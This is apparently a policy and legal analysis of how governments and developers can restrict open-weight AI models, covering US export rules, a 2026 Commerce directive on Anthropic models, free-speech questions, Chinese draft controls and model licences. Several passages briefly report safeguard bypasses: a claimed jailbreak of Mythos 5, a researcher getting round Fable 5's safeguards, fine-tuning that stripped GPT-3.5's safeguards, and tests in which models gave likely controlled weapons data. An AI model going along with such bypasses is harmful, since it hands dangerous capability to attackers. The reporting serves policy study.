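The wording about dissemination matters because many open-weight models come with conditions. Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use but let people redistribute the model, so on a plain reading Llama counted as published. A developer that gave its weights only to approved partners who promised not to share them would not have published them. If an American company fine-tuned a published model and kept the result to itself, the EAR would apply to that unpublished derivative, even though they don't apply to the original.

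Weapons come under separate rules, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These also exclude public information, but Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the exclusion is narrower. It covers information released through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and certain university research, whereas the EAR exclusion covers information on any website open to the public. Weights trained specially for a weapon may remain controlled even after someone posts them online.

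### Rules that depend on the user

Four American end-use and end-user rules could apply to models. Two of them cover items, and two cover the work a person does.

| Rule | What needs a licence | Where | Does it cover published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military end use (EAR 744.21) | Sending an item to a military user or for a military use | Any item for Russia and Belarus; only listed items for China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela | No |
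| Military intelligence (EAR 744.22) | Sending an item to a military intelligence body or for its work | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and embargoed states such as Iran | No |
| Support by US persons (EAR 744.6) | Work that helps with weapons of mass destruction, missiles or military intelligence | Varies by weapon; for military intelligence, the same countries as 744.22 | Yes, if an American helps someone use them |
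| Defence services (ITAR) | Helping foreigners make, modify or use weapons, or training their forces | Nearly everywhere | Yes, if the help concerns a weapon or military training |

The military end-use rule defines its terms broadly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a military user can be a national police force or a company whose work supports military uses, and a military use can be the maintenance of a listed weapon. But for China, the rule covers only the items listed in *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* (CustomsMobile), and a general language model does not obviously fit any of them. BIS can still restrict individual sales of unlisted items by sending the exporter an "is informed" notice, which states that a particular sale needs a licence.

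In July 2024 BIS proposed to close the gap. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reported in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rules* (2024) that the change would eliminate the appendix. The appendix was still in the regulations in late August 2026.

The rule on US persons, by contrast, doesn't require an item. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids Americans to "support" the listed activities without a licence, and support includes any contract, service or employment that they know may help those activities. BIS clarified in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) that the rule applies even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. The exclusion for published files appears in the section's part on chip-making but not in its general prohibitions. An American who helps a Chinese military intelligence unit therefore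 can't rely on the model having been free to download.

This rule covers only military intelligence, weapons of mass destruction and missiles (a term that includes some unmanned aircraft). It doesn't cover help for an ordinary infantry or logistics unit. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), one of the July 2024 proposals, would have extended the rule to ordinary military users, but the August 2026 text has no such extension.

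The ITAR cover some of the same activities as section 744.6, which does not apply where the ITAR already require a licence. The ITAR define a defence service as helping foreigners with almost any stage in the life of a weapon, from design to use, and also include military training. The definition has no exception for advice based on public information.

### The short life of control number 4E091

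The United States has only once created a control specifically for model weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule best known for dividing countries into tiers for the export of AI chips. The rule also added control number 4E091, which covered the weights of advanced closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule exempted any model whose weights were public. The exclusion for published files would have had much the same effect, but the exemption made clear that BIS did not intend to control open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was below the threshold, so the rule would not have covered it even without the exemption.

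The threshold was even further from the models that guide drones. Training on an image takes roughly three times the 16.5 billion operations that the small version of YOLOv5 needs to process one. Its developers' standard recipe goes through about 118,000 photographs 300 times, so the whole run takes

118,000 × 300 × 3 × 16.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is less than one 50-millionth of the threshold. A limit based on training compute can identify the most capable general models, as this one was meant to, but it can't cover a specialised detector, even if someone puts it on a weapon.

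In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. More than a year later, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, still described 4E091 as a requirement that BIS was not enforcing. 4E091 may therefore have formally remained in the regulations after the administration abandoned the policy behind it.

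### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict two models that only their developer, Anthropic, could download. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

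Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was a version it had blocked from such work. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Reddie's slightly different account, an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive passed this on. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and also affected models that had been on sale for months.

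The order covered foreigners inside the United States because the "deemed export" doctrine treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. It therefore affected Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers that evening.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for certain "trusted partners" using Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts to exploit the flaw (Kanchwala, *Anthropic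 Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

The legal basis for the controls was weaker than their effect. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress said they believed that Lutnick had sent an "is informed" notice under section 744.22, the military intelligence rule. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says he also invoked a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The members asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as this law requires.

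They also asked what evidence there was of a risk from military intelligence. Section 744.22 names a few countries, but the notice applied worldwide. Commerce may have reasoned that a customer in a friendly country could pass on its access, since the department's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentions "diversion risks". If that possibility is enough to justify the requirement, BIS could impose it on almost any capable model that its developer has not published.

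A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since its weights stayed on its servers and only questions and answers crossed the border. Reddie calls this a regulatory gray zone. BIS had told cloud companies in a 2009 opinion that selling computing capacity to foreigners was not an export of the computers. Anthropic complied with the order, and the controls ended before a court had to decide the question.

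Critics of the directive point to how quickly alternatives appeared. The Chinese developer Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the market's reply and argue that the shutdown led foreign customers to distrust American services and pushed them towards Chinese open models. They may be right about trust, but one day is too short to prepare a major release, so the timing was at least partly luck. GLM-5.2 was also unlikely to match Mythos 5 for hacking. According to the House committees that reported on Chinese models in November, no Chinese open model came near the cyber abilities of even the older Mythos Preview until September. For those 18 days, the order probably kept foreign users from something they could not download elsewhere, but it also kept American defenders from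 using it, at least until 26 June.

If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5 before 12 June, the notice would have had nothing to apply to. The members of Congress touched on this when they asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability.

### Four transfers

Suppose an American company posts the weights of a general language model on a public website. It needs no licence, even if it expects the Chinese army to download them, because published weights are not subject to the EAR and the rules on exports to military users cover only items that are. BIS could act while the weights are still private by sending a notice like the one Anthropic received, although the constitutional protection of speech might prevent that. Officials would learn of the posting at the same time as everyone else, and they would not learn who had downloaded the weights for use in a weapon.

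If an engineer trains target-recognition weights for a weapon and privately sends them to a foreign arms maker, the ITAR probably cover the weights as software directly related to that weapon. The engineer would then need a State Department licence for most countries, including many allies. If the weights are an ordinary civilian detector, the rules depend on the buyer. Section 744.21 covers any such weights sent to a Russian arms maker, but for a Chinese one BIS would have to rely on a listed category, the Entity List or an individual notice.

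Export controls on model weights are hard to enforce. A small detection model can be sent by email, and some exporters don't realise that they are exporting anything. SIPRI says that enforcement has to rely on special procedures, such as audits in which investigators search a company's computers for traces of past transfers. Investigators need a reason to suspect a company before they audit it, and that reason usually has to come from a colleague, a rival or a recovered weapon.

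The engineer with the civilian detector can also avoid the EAR simply by publishing the detector's weights and telling the arms maker where to find them. Once published, the weights are no longer subject to the EAR. Doing the same with weights trained for a weapon is much riskier, because the ITAR's exclusion for published information is narrower.

If a consultant advises a foreign military on fine-tuning a published model, no controlled file changes hands, so section 744.21 doesn't apply. Section 744.6 does apply if the consultant is American and the client is a Chinese military intelligence unit that wants something like ChatBIT, and BIS would presume against a licence. If the client is an ordinary army unit that wants the model to guide drones, the work is probably a defence service under the ITAR. Helping the unit sort maintenance records is a less clear case, because the records aren't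 weapons but the help may count as military training if soldiers attend. Section 744.6 and the ITAR mostly don't apply to a consultant who isn't American and works outside the United States.

Advice leaves few traces, but giving it often takes months and involves contracts, salaries and flights. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve charges that included providing hacking services for the United Arab Emirates without a State Department licence. A former colleague had described the programme to Reuters two years earlier. The case didn't involve AI models, but the men were similarly selling skill with software to a foreign government. It also shows how authorities can learn of such work from team members, who may talk.

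The last transfer is the sale of hosted access. The June directive treated this as an export, and Just Security argues that the company that develops and runs a model is also the most plausible exporter of its answers. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, models from four leading American developers all produced information that probably counted as controlled weapons data in at least one category. The testers asked direct questions without jailbreaks, but they didn't build anything to check the answers, so the tests are stronger evidence that models give such information than that the information works.

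Authorities are more likely to discover misuse when a company hosts the model, because officials can demand the host's accounts and logs. But the host may not know who its customers are. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and the hacker who attacked South Korean banks probably bought access to DeepSeek through a reseller. The legal theory of June also fails for a company that hosts a published model, because published weights are not subject to the EAR. An American host would still break section 744.6 if it knowingly served a Chinese military intelligence unit, but serving an ordinary Chinese army unit might be legal unless BIS or the sanctions rules had named it.

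### Testing the chokepoint argument

The four transfers support only a narrower version of Khawam's argument that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Controls can work at the point of public posting only before the weights are posted. A private transfer has an identifiable sender who breaks the law, but officials can rarely detect the transfer, and a recipient who can use a public model doesn't need a private transfer.

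Controls on advice are more promising because they apply to the adviser rather than the file, so they still work after the weights are published. Their value depends on how much the client needs American help. Russian developers already adapt Llama and Qwen themselves, and China has plenty of engineers who can fine-tune a model. Losing a consultant might delay a less experienced army for months. Restricting advice would therefore hinder some users, but not most.

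Khawam's argument fits hosted access best, because a government can order the provider to close accounts. But this applies fully only to closed models with no open equivalent. If a published model is good enough for the job, the customer can switch to another host or buy a server. The American controls that still matter are then those on hardware.

The most useful legal change for published models would probably be the 2024 proposal to extend section 744.6 to ordinary military users. It would cover both a consultant and an American company that hosts an open model for a foreign army, and BIS would not have to decide whether a set of weights is an item. It would not cover a Chinese company helping the Chinese army.

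## Whether governments can restrict the publication of weights

A government that wants to keep a model's weights out of circulation has to act before the developer publishes them. So far, governments have mostly left the decision to developers. To restrict publication, a government would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish and, in the United States, defend the decision against a free-speech challenge. It would also have to deal with foreign developers, who might publish equally capable models.

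### Testing, tiers, licences and bans

The mildest proposal is to test models before release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, advises developers to take core safety measures before releasing any model, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues go further and propose that government safety institutes set thresholds for particular threats. A developer might then have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model meets a defined standard.

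They combine this with tiers of access. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded the safety threshold but was useful to science, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

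Giving weights only to credentialed researchers has a poor record. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights stay with the host.

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission to publish the weights of any model above a set threshold. Regulators could base the threshold on training compute, as the EU does when it presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. They could also use the number of parameters, which is easy to check but a poor measure of danger. Tests of what the model can do are more relevant, but testers would have to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Otherwise the licensing decision would be based on safeguards that a user can remove, rather than on the model's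 underlying abilities.

A ban on publishing some class of model would need the same kind of threshold as a licence, so governments would still have to decide which models are dangerous.

### Does closure move the risk elsewhere?

The main argument for restriction is that release is permanent. Özcan and colleagues add that voluntary caution fails when developers disagree. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, an open model released with minimal constraints, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, these benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but nobody was required to check before DeepSeek released it.

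*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restricting open models because, without a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where oversight is minimal. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia data-centre chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

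Neither example of evasion involves a restriction on releasing a model. The smugglers could buy chips that had already been made, but someone would have to steal weights from a developer's own servers before anyone could smuggle them. The employees used public AI tools that their employers had banned, which is weak evidence of what an army would do if a new open model were never released.

The use of a downloaded model on a private computer is also among the hardest to monitor. If the developer of the next model did not publish its weights, some people would pay for hosted access instead, which would make their use easier to monitor.

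The displacement argument works better for suppliers. A company that can't get an American open model can download a Chinese one, and the US government loses any influence it had over the model's design. The paper's point about fairness is also strong. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI models need. Elsewhere, open weights may be the only way to run a good model without sending data to a foreign company.

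Özcan and colleagues could reply that tiered access differs from closure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* itself predicts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity open to audit, so the two sides agree on more than they seem to. They would still disagree about a health ministry that wants to keep patient records on its own servers, because a sandbox doesn't allow that and a programme for credentialed researchers may not admit the ministry.

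The paper's other objection is that restriction doesn't address the main weakness, since fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from hosted models too. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But OpenAI, as the host, could have deleted the fine-tuned version. The paper's preferred alternative is to put safeguards into the chips that run models. Most chips in use would still lack them for years, so this approach doesn't resolve what to do about a model that is ready for release now.

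### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a developer could challenge any of these restrictions under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get permission before they publish. A rule that targets speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Rules aimed at what a file does, regardless of the ideas it expresses, usually face a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny.

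The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the U.S. government regulated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled, two to one, that his code was speech and that requiring a license to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel objected that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate court review. But it stressed that it was not ruling that all software is expressive. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision never became a binding precedent.

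Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though courts should also consider what the code does. A year later, a third court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but they allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did.

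The gun-file cases resolved fewer questions. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for 3D-printing a pistol, which people had already downloaded about 100,000 times. The group sued. In 2016 an appeals court gave priority to national security and refused to let the group resume posting while the case continued, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. At the request of several states, a judge blocked the settlement, mainly because officials had not followed the required procedures. BIS later wrote the rule that keeps some gun files under export control even after publication.

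These cases favour people who publish code that other people read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions to a machine. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, compares AI systems to tools for producing expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are themselves "pure speech" because they model expressive activity.

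Rozenshtein's view seems closer to the reasoning of the encryption cases, since nobody reads a model's weights to learn what a programmer thinks. The pure-speech argument is also hard to extend to models that don't produce language, such as an object detector that draws boxes around vehicles. The models with the most direct battlefield use may therefore have the weakest claim to protection, although they are so small and common that licensing them would achieve little.

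No one can be sure whether courts would treat model weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) therefore proposes that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because a court that decided weights were speech could otherwise strike down the whole system after developers had spent years complying with it.

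The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal and get a prompt ruling from a judge. For weights, this might mean that the government has a few weeks to decide and must prove the danger. Commerce's June order to Anthropic instead required the company to comply first and argue afterwards. Careful testing of a large model takes time, however, so with a short deadline the government may have to decide before the testers have finished.

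A ban on Chinese weights could also conflict with Americans' right to receive foreign publications. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in 2025 the Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, mainly because the app collected Americans' data. A Chinese model that runs on an American company's own servers need not send data to China, so the government would need a different justification, such as hidden flaws in the model.

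### The American debate after Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that many American companies considered nearly as good as American ones and cheaper. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported, from anonymous sources, that the release revived several ideas that officials had dropped in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
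- The White House could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about Chinese developers.
- Commerce could use its powers over technology supply chains, for which it had already drafted rules.

One source expected government procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models, an approach it called "slower and more durable" than a ban. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, opposed the campaign and accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to remove their open-source competitors. These companies stand to gain from a ban, but the security concerns may still be valid.

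A listing restricts only supplies to a company, and an American who downloads DeepSeek's published weights isn't supplying DeepSeek with anything. At least for weights, the legal effect is therefore narrower than Axios suggested when it wrote that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access" without a licence. A listing would limit the developer's access to American technology and frighten some customers. To stop Americans using the models, Commerce would need its supply-chain powers, which it used in 2024 to ban the sale of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software.

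The US administration has hesitated even to blacklist companies. An interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but by June 2026 the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) attributes the news to two people who spoke to Reuters, and quotes China's foreign ministry objecting to the list in general.

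Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House's unpublished August framework for voluntary testing explicitly says it should not be read as restricting open models after release. The framework could hardly have covered Kimi K3 anyway, because it depends on developers wanting good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately.

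Commerce's actions in November dealt with chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule on sales to third-party data centres in other countries. On 24 November Commerce added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed to the Entity List, because it suspected them of diverting AI chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, but this listing doesn't restrict anyone's use of them.

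### Beijing's draft controls

China's government could do more than the US government to limit the supply of open models, because Chinese companies publish the strongest ones. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that the Chinese government can certainly stop these releases and has evidently judged the risk acceptable so far. He thinks it has good reasons to allow them, since open models spread Chinese technology abroad, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and suit companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. If he is right about chips, American chip controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their weights.

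Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models, since China already monitors its internet closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so. When he wrote in August, an American and British government assessment had rated the top Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking. In September, Zhipu's newest open model reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview, so his explanation for why Beijing has not acted may already be out of date.

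*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that officials had already discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could restrict models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. Like the abandoned American compute threshold, this size limit would miss the small detectors that guide drones.

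China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Xinhua reports that they would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry says it wants to keep such tools away from people who might attack critical infrastructure.

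The draft is permissive about publication, however. Xinhua reports that developers who open-source AI technology would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied. Technology that is already public would be exempt. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but foreigners could keep using the same model through a website or an API. The American order to Anthropic in June, by contrast, restricted hosted access.

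Public comment closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies with the commerce ministry before sending them abroad, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, published by Ifeng. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to state television said companies could carry on selling "as usual".

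Registration could still matter, because the ministry would learn of a release in advance. If a future model alarmed officials in Beijing, they could make the automatic licence discretionary without building a new system. For now, the draft lets them stop publication, but they have promised hardly ever to do so.

### Whose use each measure would limit

Most of the American proposals would protect Americans from Chinese models. They would not stop foreign armies from using either country's models.

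| Measure | Status | Effect on foreign military use | Effect on Americans' use of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence to publish weights | Proposal | Limits it if no equally good model is public | None |
| Entity List for Chinese developers | Committee approved DeepSeek; administration held off | None for released weights; may slow later models | Discourages it |
| Liability for hosts | Dropped in 2025, revived in July 2026 | None | Limits it |
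| Security warning | Dropped in 2025, revived in July 2026 | None | Discourages it |
| Procurement rules | Under discussion | None | Limits it among government suppliers |
| Supply-chain rules | Drafted and dropped in 2025, revived in July 2026 | None | Could ban it |
| China's draft catalogue | Comment closed; registration in force | Could limit armies outside China if officials refused licences | Could cut off new models |

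Barring American banks from running Qwen would not stop a Russian staff officer from running it on a server in Moscow. Domestic limits may still be worthwhile for reasons other than preventing repurposing, such as keeping models with hidden flaws out of American power companies.

### Acting alone and acting together

If the United States alone restricted the publication of weights, foreign users could switch to Chinese models. American developers already keep most of their strongest models closed, so a licensing law would mainly affect companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI when they release open ones. Those companies would lose customers abroad, and the law would do little to limit what foreign armies can use.

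Withholding a model can still provide time, about five months in the case of Mythos Preview. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the task. Software companies can use such a delay to fix flaws, but an army planning a new command system would probably wait until it ended.

A Chinese restriction would have a larger effect on everyone outside China because it would remove the best alternatives. Russia would have to rely on older weights, weaker models or a private deal with a Chinese company. The Chinese army would lose nothing, since the government could have developers supply it directly. American developers could likewise supply the Pentagon, so neither country's restriction would do much to weaken the other's military.

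It would make more sense for the American and Chinese governments to act together against users they both fear, such as criminals and armed groups. Suppose ten developers worldwide could build a dangerous model, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of not publishing it. The chance that nobody published it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If American and Chinese law reliably bound eight of the ten, the chance would rise to 0.9², or 81 percent. The numbers are invented and real developers copy each other's decisions, but the example shows why a law covering most developers can achieve more than separate promises to be careful.

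Such an agreement would be difficult. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither commits them to restricting weights. Each would suspect the other of letting its companies publish when it suited them. France's Mistral and other developers would also have to join, or they would become the new source of weights. Both governments would have to protect unpublished weights from theft, since a single stolen copy posted online would undo the restriction for that model.

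No restriction on publishing weights would affect the models that anyone can already download. Hackers who need to find new flaws in well-defended software will find these models less useful as they age, but fraudsters, makers of abuse images and drone builders can keep using them for years.

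## Licences, hosting sites and legal duties on people who adapt models

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer, hosting sites and governments still have some influence over how people use them. The developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, hosting sites can delete files or limit who downloads them, and legislatures can impose duties on people who adapt models. All of these measures require an identifiable person or company to act against.

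### How a use restriction binds a user

A licence permits something the law would otherwise forbid, usually copying a copyrighted work, and the owner can attach conditions. Copyright covers source code, so anyone who copies a program must follow its licence or infringe the copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted that the author of free software could sue for infringement when a user broke the licence's conditions. The conditions apply even to a user who got the program from a friend, because only the copyright owner can permit copying.

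The same reasoning may not apply to weights. Copyright requires a human author, and an automatic training process produces the weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, consider weights less likely than code to qualify for copyright, though no court has settled the question. If weights don't qualify, the licence is only a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it.

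Suppose Anna accepts Meta's terms, downloads a Llama model and gives a copy to Boris, who hasn't accepted them. If Meta owns a copyright in the weights, it can sue Boris for using them outside the licence. If it owns no copyright, it can sue only Anna, and only for what she did. Anna's agreement also has to be clear because, as Chae and colleagues point out, American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had real notice of them.

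A restriction carries over to derivative models only if the licence requires people to pass it on. Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a Llama derivative to include the agreement. But Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face into software projects on GitHub and found that developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 percent of the transitions from model to project. Some of those developers probably never read the original licence.

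Normally only the licensor can sue a user who breaches a model's licence. A court can order the user to stop and to pay damages, but a developer that gives its model away will struggle to show that it lost money. An order to stop is more useful, provided the user has an office or a bank account within the court's reach.

A developer usually can't enforce a licence against a foreign army by suing. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, except over commercial dealings, and running an army is a standard example of a non-commercial activity. Even if the developer won, it would have trouble collecting, because American law also protects a foreign state's military property from seizure. The developer can't enforce a licence against an anonymous criminal either, because it doesn't know whom to sue.

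Copyright would not let an American developer stop the US army from using its model. Under a federal statute, a copyright owner can claim compensation when the US government infringes the copyright, but cannot get a court order stopping the infringement.

### What the main licences allow

Meta's policy for Llama prohibits military use, but in November 2024, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta made an exception for American government agencies and defence contractors. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025) describes the permitted purposes as cybersecurity and intelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) objects that the American military got permission at least five months after the Chinese army had "deployed" a model based on Llama. "Deployed" is too strong for a system known from a research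 paper, but the objection is otherwise fair. American contractors had legal and reputational reasons to wait for the exception, while the Chinese researchers used Llama without permission.

Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, list forbidden uses, and every derivative must keep those restrictions. The research group BigScience wrote one for its language model BLOOM, and the first public versions of Stable Diffusion came with another. The Stable Diffusion licence forbade any use that exploits or harms children, so offenders who fine-tuned the model to make child abuse images were breaking it. The licence is unlikely to have deterred them, since they were already risking prison.

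The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences do not list prohibited uses. They follow open-source rules, which do not allow a licence to exclude any field of activity, including weapons. Some developers publish a separate use policy alongside one of these licences, but Chae and colleagues argue that this rarely works. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and change the work, sets out all the conditions for redistributing it and does not require the user to accept anything, so a separate policy would take back permission the licence has already given. An arms maker can therefore fine-tune an Apache-licensed model for a missile without breaking the licence, although export-control law may still apply.

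The strongest Chinese open models mostly come with permissive terms:

- **Qwen.** Alibaba mainly uses Apache 2.0. It also has a usage policy, but its model pages and licences don't mention it.
- **DeepSeek.** The company wrote its own agreement for some models, with an attachment that forbids military use. Chae and colleagues describe this as its practice for all models except distilled ones, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and did the same with several later models.
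- **Kimi.** Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence. The added condition requires very large commercial services to display the model's name, and it does not restrict what anyone uses the model for.

DeepSeek built some of its distilled models on Meta's Llama models, so they carry both the MIT licence and Meta's terms. A military user who reads only the MIT licence would think their use was allowed.

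A Russian or Chinese officer can easily find a good model whose licence doesn't restrict military use. If every developer adopted Meta's old terms, which banned military use, the officer would have to break a licence, but at little risk.

### The terms attached to 500 popular models

In their position paper, Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 for a model card (the page that describes a model), a use policy and a licence.

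| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields in the documentation | 376 | 75.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Permissive licence, mainly Apache 2.0 or MIT | 307 | 61.4% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Of the 106 models with a use policy, 89 had it in a custom licence such as Llama's. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy mentioned in their model cards. The count excludes Alibaba's policy because someone downloading its Qwen models would not come across it. Qwen models made up another 19.2 percent of the sample, so counting them would have raised the share with a policy to about 40 percent. Excluding them seems right for a study of what binds users, but the low share partly reflects where Alibaba publishes its policy.

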